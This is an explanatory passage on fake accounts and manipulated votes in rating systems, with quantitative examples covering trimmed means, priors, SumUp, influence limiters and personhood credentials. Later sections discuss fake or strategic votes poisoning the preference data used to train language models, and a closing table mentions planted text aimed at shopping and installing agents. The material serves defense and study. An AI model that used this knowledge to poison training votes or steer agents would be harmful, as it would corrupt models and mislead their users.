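Many sites prefer to weight all accounts equally and use a more robust average, which helps less than people might expect. Suppose an item has 100 honest ratings, 20 at each level from one to five stars, so they average 3.0. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds fake five-star ratings. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest 10% of ratings. The prior-weighted average includes 20 imaginary ratings of 3.0, the site's overall average in this example.

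| Score | 10 fakes | 30 fakes | 100 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.18 | 3.46 | 4.00 |
| Median | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 3.23 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Prior-weighted average | 3.15 | 3.40 | 3.91 |

The median does not change with the first 19 fakes, then jumps to 4 by the 21st. As long as fakes are a minority, a median stays within the range of the honest values. This helps with a quantity like trade size, where one fake could be a million times too large. But honest star ratings already cover the whole scale, so this limit gives little protection here.

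The trimmed mean does worse than the plain mean because it discards honest one-star ratings while keeping most of the fake ratings at the top. Both methods work better when honest ratings are close together and there are few fakes.

The prior-weighted average is most useful for new items. With m imaginary ratings, the score is:

(m × site average + sum of ratings) ÷ (m + number of ratings)

In this example, a single fake five-star rating raises a new item's score only to 3.10. Reaching 4.5 would take 60 fakes. These would cost about $1,160 at the $19.37 price of a fake review in the earlier Amazon example, but $6 on a site where an account costs $0.10. The prior raises the number of fakes an attacker needs by a fixed amount, so it protects little where fakes are cheap. It also holds back good new products, since one whose genuine ratings average 4.8 stars needs 100 of them before its score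 reaches 4.5.

### Counting a group once

A site that finds a group of accounts acting together can count the group as one voter. In the example with 30 fakes, this lowers the score from 3.46 to (300 + 5) ÷ 101 = 3.02.

If the site recognizes only half the group, the other 15 fakes still count in full, and the score is (300 + 5 + 75) ÷ 116 = 3.28. Finding half the fakes removes only about 40% of the distortion, because each added fake moves the average less than the one before.

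Mistaking honest raters for fakes can distort the score as much as an attack. Suppose there are no fakes, but the 20 honest people who gave five stars all came from the same newsletter, and the site takes them for a paid group. Counting them as one vote lowers the score from 3.0 to 2.53, a slightly bigger change than the 30 fakes caused. A site that isn't sure can give each member of the group half a vote. The 30 fakes would then raise the score to 3.26, and halving the newsletter readers' votes by mistake would lower it to 2.78.

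### Passing trust along social links

Scores that start from an account the site already trusts aren't symmetric, so Cheng and Friedman's theorem doesn't cover them. Loiseau gives two examples. One scores each account by how much trust could flow to it from the trusted account. Extra accounts can't raise an attacker's score under this method, though they may still improve the attacker's rank. The other, PathRank, follows paths from the trusted account and resists attempts to use extra accounts to improve either score or rank.

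These guarantees suit the case of a seller who wants one good reputation, but they don't protect a vote count. An attacker's fake accounts can each score slightly lower than the main account and still win the vote together. Stannat and colleagues therefore use a stricter test that adds up the gains of all the attacker's accounts.

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes SumUp, a system that limits how many votes fake accounts can cast. A vote counts only if it can travel from the voter to a trusted "collector" along links between people who know each other. Away from the collector, each link can carry one vote. An attacker who has persuaded honest users to make 100 links to fake accounts can therefore cast about 100 votes, whether the attacker has 1,000 fake accounts or a million.

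If the few links next to the collector could also carry only one vote each, they would block honest votes. The collector therefore hands out tickets, about one for each vote it expects. Each account keeps one ticket and passes the rest outward. A link can carry one vote, plus one more for each ticket that passed along it.

The researchers tested SumUp on the YouTube and Flickr social networks and an artificial one, with 100 links to the attacker. On average, it counted at most one fake vote per link, and it kept over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of users voted. An earlier system, SybilLimit, would let through 10 to 30 fake votes per link in a network of a million users. On data from the news site Digg, SumUp flagged hundreds of articles the site had marked as popular. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers judged that at least half of the flagged articles showed strong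 evidence of a Sybil attack.

The guarantee depends on links being hard to get. Tran and colleagues assume that links reflect offline relationships, but many people accept friend requests from strangers, and an attacker can also pay for links. The limit applies to each item separately, so 100 fake votes can still outweigh 50 honest ones on an article.

SumUp can also fail if an attacker is close to the collector, where links carry many votes. The collector therefore reports bad votes, and SumUp reduces the capacity of the links that carried them, eventually removing those links. This sometimes leaves honest users unable to vote, so SumUp slowly restores the links. People with few connections are the most likely to be cut off, and the median user in the YouTube data had only two.

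### Making accounts earn their influence

A recommender doesn't need social links if it can check whether an account's ratings turn out to be useful. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a method called the influence limiter. It records how each new rating changes the prediction for another user, such as Maya, and waits for Maya to rate the item.

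Suppose the recommender predicts that Maya will give a film 3 stars, and an account's five-star rating raises this to 3.5. If Maya then gives it 4 stars, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.25, and the account earns 0.75 points. If she gives it 2 stars, the error rises from 1 to 2.25, and the account loses 1.25 points. The limiter shrinks each account's influence in advance so that the account can never lose more points than it has.

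Every account starts with a balance of c ÷ n, where n is the number of fakes the designer wants to withstand and c is the total damage the designer will accept. If n is 1,000 and c is 1, each account starts with 0.001 points. An attacker with 1,000 fakes can then add at most 1 point of error in total, after subtracting any improvements the fakes have made. This limit doesn't depend on the number of honest users. Copying earlier ratings earns no points, because it leaves the prediction unchanged and so doesn't improve it.

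Honest newcomers also start with almost no influence, so the recommender discards most of what they know. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows with log(n ÷ c), and that any method with the same guarantee must lose about as much in the worst case. A recommender needs many ratings to distinguish an informed newcomer from someone guessing at random.

To illustrate the logarithm, suppose an account's balance doubles with each useful rating, it has full influence at 1 point, and c is 1. Each honest rater then gives about ten ratings with reduced influence if the system protects against 1,000 fakes, and about 20 if it protects against a million. That is a small loss on a film site where people rate hundreds of films. On a shopping site where most people write five reviews in their lives, nearly everyone would have almost no influence. If the number of fakes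 has no limit, protection requires ignoring every rater.

The limiter restricts the total damage across all items, not the damage to any one item, so an attacker can run accounts that rate accurately for months and then use all the influence they have gained on a single product. The method also counts only the immediate effect of a rating and ignores how it may distort later predictions. Resnick and Sami regard this as a serious gap because attackers can often work out what a well-known algorithm will do. And if fake accounts are among the users whose ratings determine how much influence each account gets, they can increase one another's influence. It would be safer to use only ratings from long-standing or verified users for this purpose.

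How easily fake accounts can move a score also depends on the algorithm that computes it. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) found that two classes of algorithm, which they call linear and asymptotically linear, are more robust to manipulation than the common ones that look for similar users.

### Making identities scarce

Influence limits and social links work better when the attacker has fewer accounts, and the simplest way to reduce that number is to charge for accounts. Loiseau mentions an entry fee as a remedy for "whitewashing", where someone misbehaves, abandons the account and returns as a new user. A refundable deposit would be fairer to honest people, because only users the site catches misbehaving would lose it.

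A fee also excludes people who have little money or no bank card, and paying by card reveals the voter's identity to the site. The introduction to Yu's tutorial in *Distributed Computing Column 43* notes that Sybil attacks are inherently hard to stop in systems where users often don't want to disclose information such as credit card numbers. Requiring a verified purchase has a similar effect on cost and privacy, and recruited reviewers on Amazon get around the requirement by accepting refunds.

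Only a trusted authority that gives each person exactly one identity could stop Sybil attacks completely. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes why this is difficult in practice. Douceur's proof gives no method for ensuring that nobody gets two identities, so somebody has to check people by hand or in person, which is slow and costly. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

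A personhood credential is a modern version of this idea with better privacy. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then use cryptography to prove to a site that they have one without revealing their name. The site receives the same code on every visit, so the holder can't open a second account there. Each site receives a different code, which prevents sites from combining their records.

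People still have reasons to object to these credentials. The issuer may need identity documents or an eye scan, which some people don't have or won't give. A leak of that data could do lasting harm, since people can't change their eyes. An issuer could refuse credentials to people it dislikes, and if many sites required them, those people would be unable to take part in any of those sites. Accepting credentials from several issuers reduces each issuer's power, but it lets one person collect several credentials unless the issuers compare their records.

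Credentials can't stop people from renting out their accounts. A thousand fake votes would require a thousand holders, which is much harder to arrange than a thousand phone numbers. But if holders in the cheapest country would rent out their accounts for $5, a fake vote costs $5 everywhere. That is 50 times the $0.10 it costs to verify an X account, and it would make many attacks unprofitable under the cost rule, though not one that can steal cryptocurrency. Privacy also makes renting harder to detect, because a site that can't link a holder's activity across sites won't notice that the same person sold votes on ten others that week.

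### Training on votes from people who may be lying

Developers often have to train a language model on votes without knowing who cast them. Much of the research on this problem assumes honest mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected version of the DPO loss for votes that have each been swapped with probability ε:

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded vote − ε × loss for the opposite vote] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

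If 75% of people prefer an answer and 10% of votes are wrong at random, 70% of the votes will favor it. The formula in effect turns the 70% back into 75%. It fails when ε, the share of wrong votes, is one half, because the votes then contain no information. The guide suggests that an ε of 5% to 20% covers most real mistakes.

Fake votes aren't spread evenly, so the correction can do harm. Suppose 200 fake accounts and ten honest people vote on whether a "wag" is an animal, and the false answer gets 95% of the votes. With ε set at 10%, the formula adds back votes that the false answer supposedly lost by mistake, which raises its support to 107%.

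DPO-PRO, a newer method, allows for the possibility that some recorded preferences are unreliable. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) tested it on a standard dataset and a simulated maternal health program, and in both it handled noisy votes better than ordinary DPO and earlier robust methods. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the usual approach of preparing for the worst possible data is too cautious. But handling noisy votes well is only weak evidence that a method can resist an organized campaign.

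The trimming method from Yang and colleagues, which drops the comparisons with the highest potential impact, accounts for a deliberate attacker. But the developer must know the maximum number of votes the attacker could have swapped, and the method's guarantee doesn't cover comparisons that the attacker adds.

Even within those limits, the guaranteed worst case can be worse with trimming than without it. Suppose an attacker can swap 100 of 10,000 comparisons. The 100 with the most potential impact average 0.15 each, and the next highest has 0.10. Without any defense, the attacker can shift the average gradient, which steers each training step, by at most 100 × 0.15 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0015. Trimming reduces this to about 0.0010. But losing 100 comparisons can also shift the gradient, by up to 0.0025 according to the paper's formula, which is more than the 0.0015 possible without trimming.

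The actual loss from trimming may be much smaller than that, so experiments are a better guide. On three preference datasets, Yang and colleagues found that trimming helped most when the swapped votes were concentrated on high-impact comparisons. Reducing the weight of those comparisons instead of dropping them gave a more gradual trade-off.

Voters can also be real people who exaggerate to get their way. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works roughly as follows. Ann cares only about accuracy and Bob only about friendliness. One style of answer scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. If both people are honest, the system picks the first style because its total benefit to them is 1, compared with 0.75 for the second. But if Ann pretends to hate friendliness as much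 as she loves accuracy, the first style's apparent total drops to 0.5 and the system picks the second. Ann's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Bob's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In the worst case, one voter who lies can make an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any method that removes every reason to lie can also perform badly, giving k voters as little as 1/k of the benefit they could have had. This follows from a classic theorem about elections, under which such a method must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

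They compromise by estimating how much each voter values each quality, such as accuracy, and taking the median across voters. If three people's weights for friendliness are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the person at 0.8 can claim −100 without changing the median. The system then allows for uncertainty by choosing the model that does best under the least favorable plausible estimates. Voters still have a small incentive to lie, but it roughly halves when each voter judges four times as many comparisons.

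The proofs assume that a voter's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known qualities and that the model can adjust each quality independently. Neither assumption is quite true of a chatbot, and the paper has no experiments testing how much this matters. The method also needs many votes from each person, but most chatbot users vote rarely. Its main limitation is that it protects only against individuals who lie on their own, so an attacker who controls most of the accounts can still set every median.

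### Who loses influence

A system that rewards accuracy can treat honest people with unusual tastes like attackers. Suppose 90% of a site's users love action films and 10% can't stand them. Someone in the minority who rates these films honestly makes the predictions worse for most users, and so loses influence. The influence limiter allows the site to avoid this by keeping a separate balance for each audience. But small audiences produce fewer ratings, so their members still take longer to earn influence.

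*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol whose guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. The guarantee limits the harm from each malicious user, but the total harm can still grow with the number of fake accounts.

Medians have a different bias, because they don't reflect how strongly people feel. If 60 raters slightly prefer short answers and 40 badly need detailed ones, the median favors short answers. An average might favor detailed ones, but it would also give more influence to anyone who pretends to care a lot.

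A site can measure these side effects before it adopts a defense by applying the new score to past votes that it has good reason to believe are honest and checking how far each item moves. It should report the results separately for new users, new items and small communities.

### Matching defenses to systems

The best combination depends on what the operator can see. A recommender's operator can see every account's history, but an AI agent usually gets only the final number, so the shop or registry that publishes the number has to protect it.

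| Entry point | Defenses to combine | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders | Influence limits for each audience, a prior for new items, groups counted once | Accounts that rate well for months, then promote one product |
| Language models trained on votes | Vote limits per person and per topic, review of sudden bursts, no popularity filter on documents | Rented accounts, and false claims on subjects with few honest votes |
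| Public model rankings | Verified logins or personhood credentials, groups counted once | Real people who vote for pay or to win a bet |
| AI agents that shop, search or install | Prior-weighted ratings, counts based only on verified users, a security check before any installation | Refunded purchases, and planted text that needs no votes |
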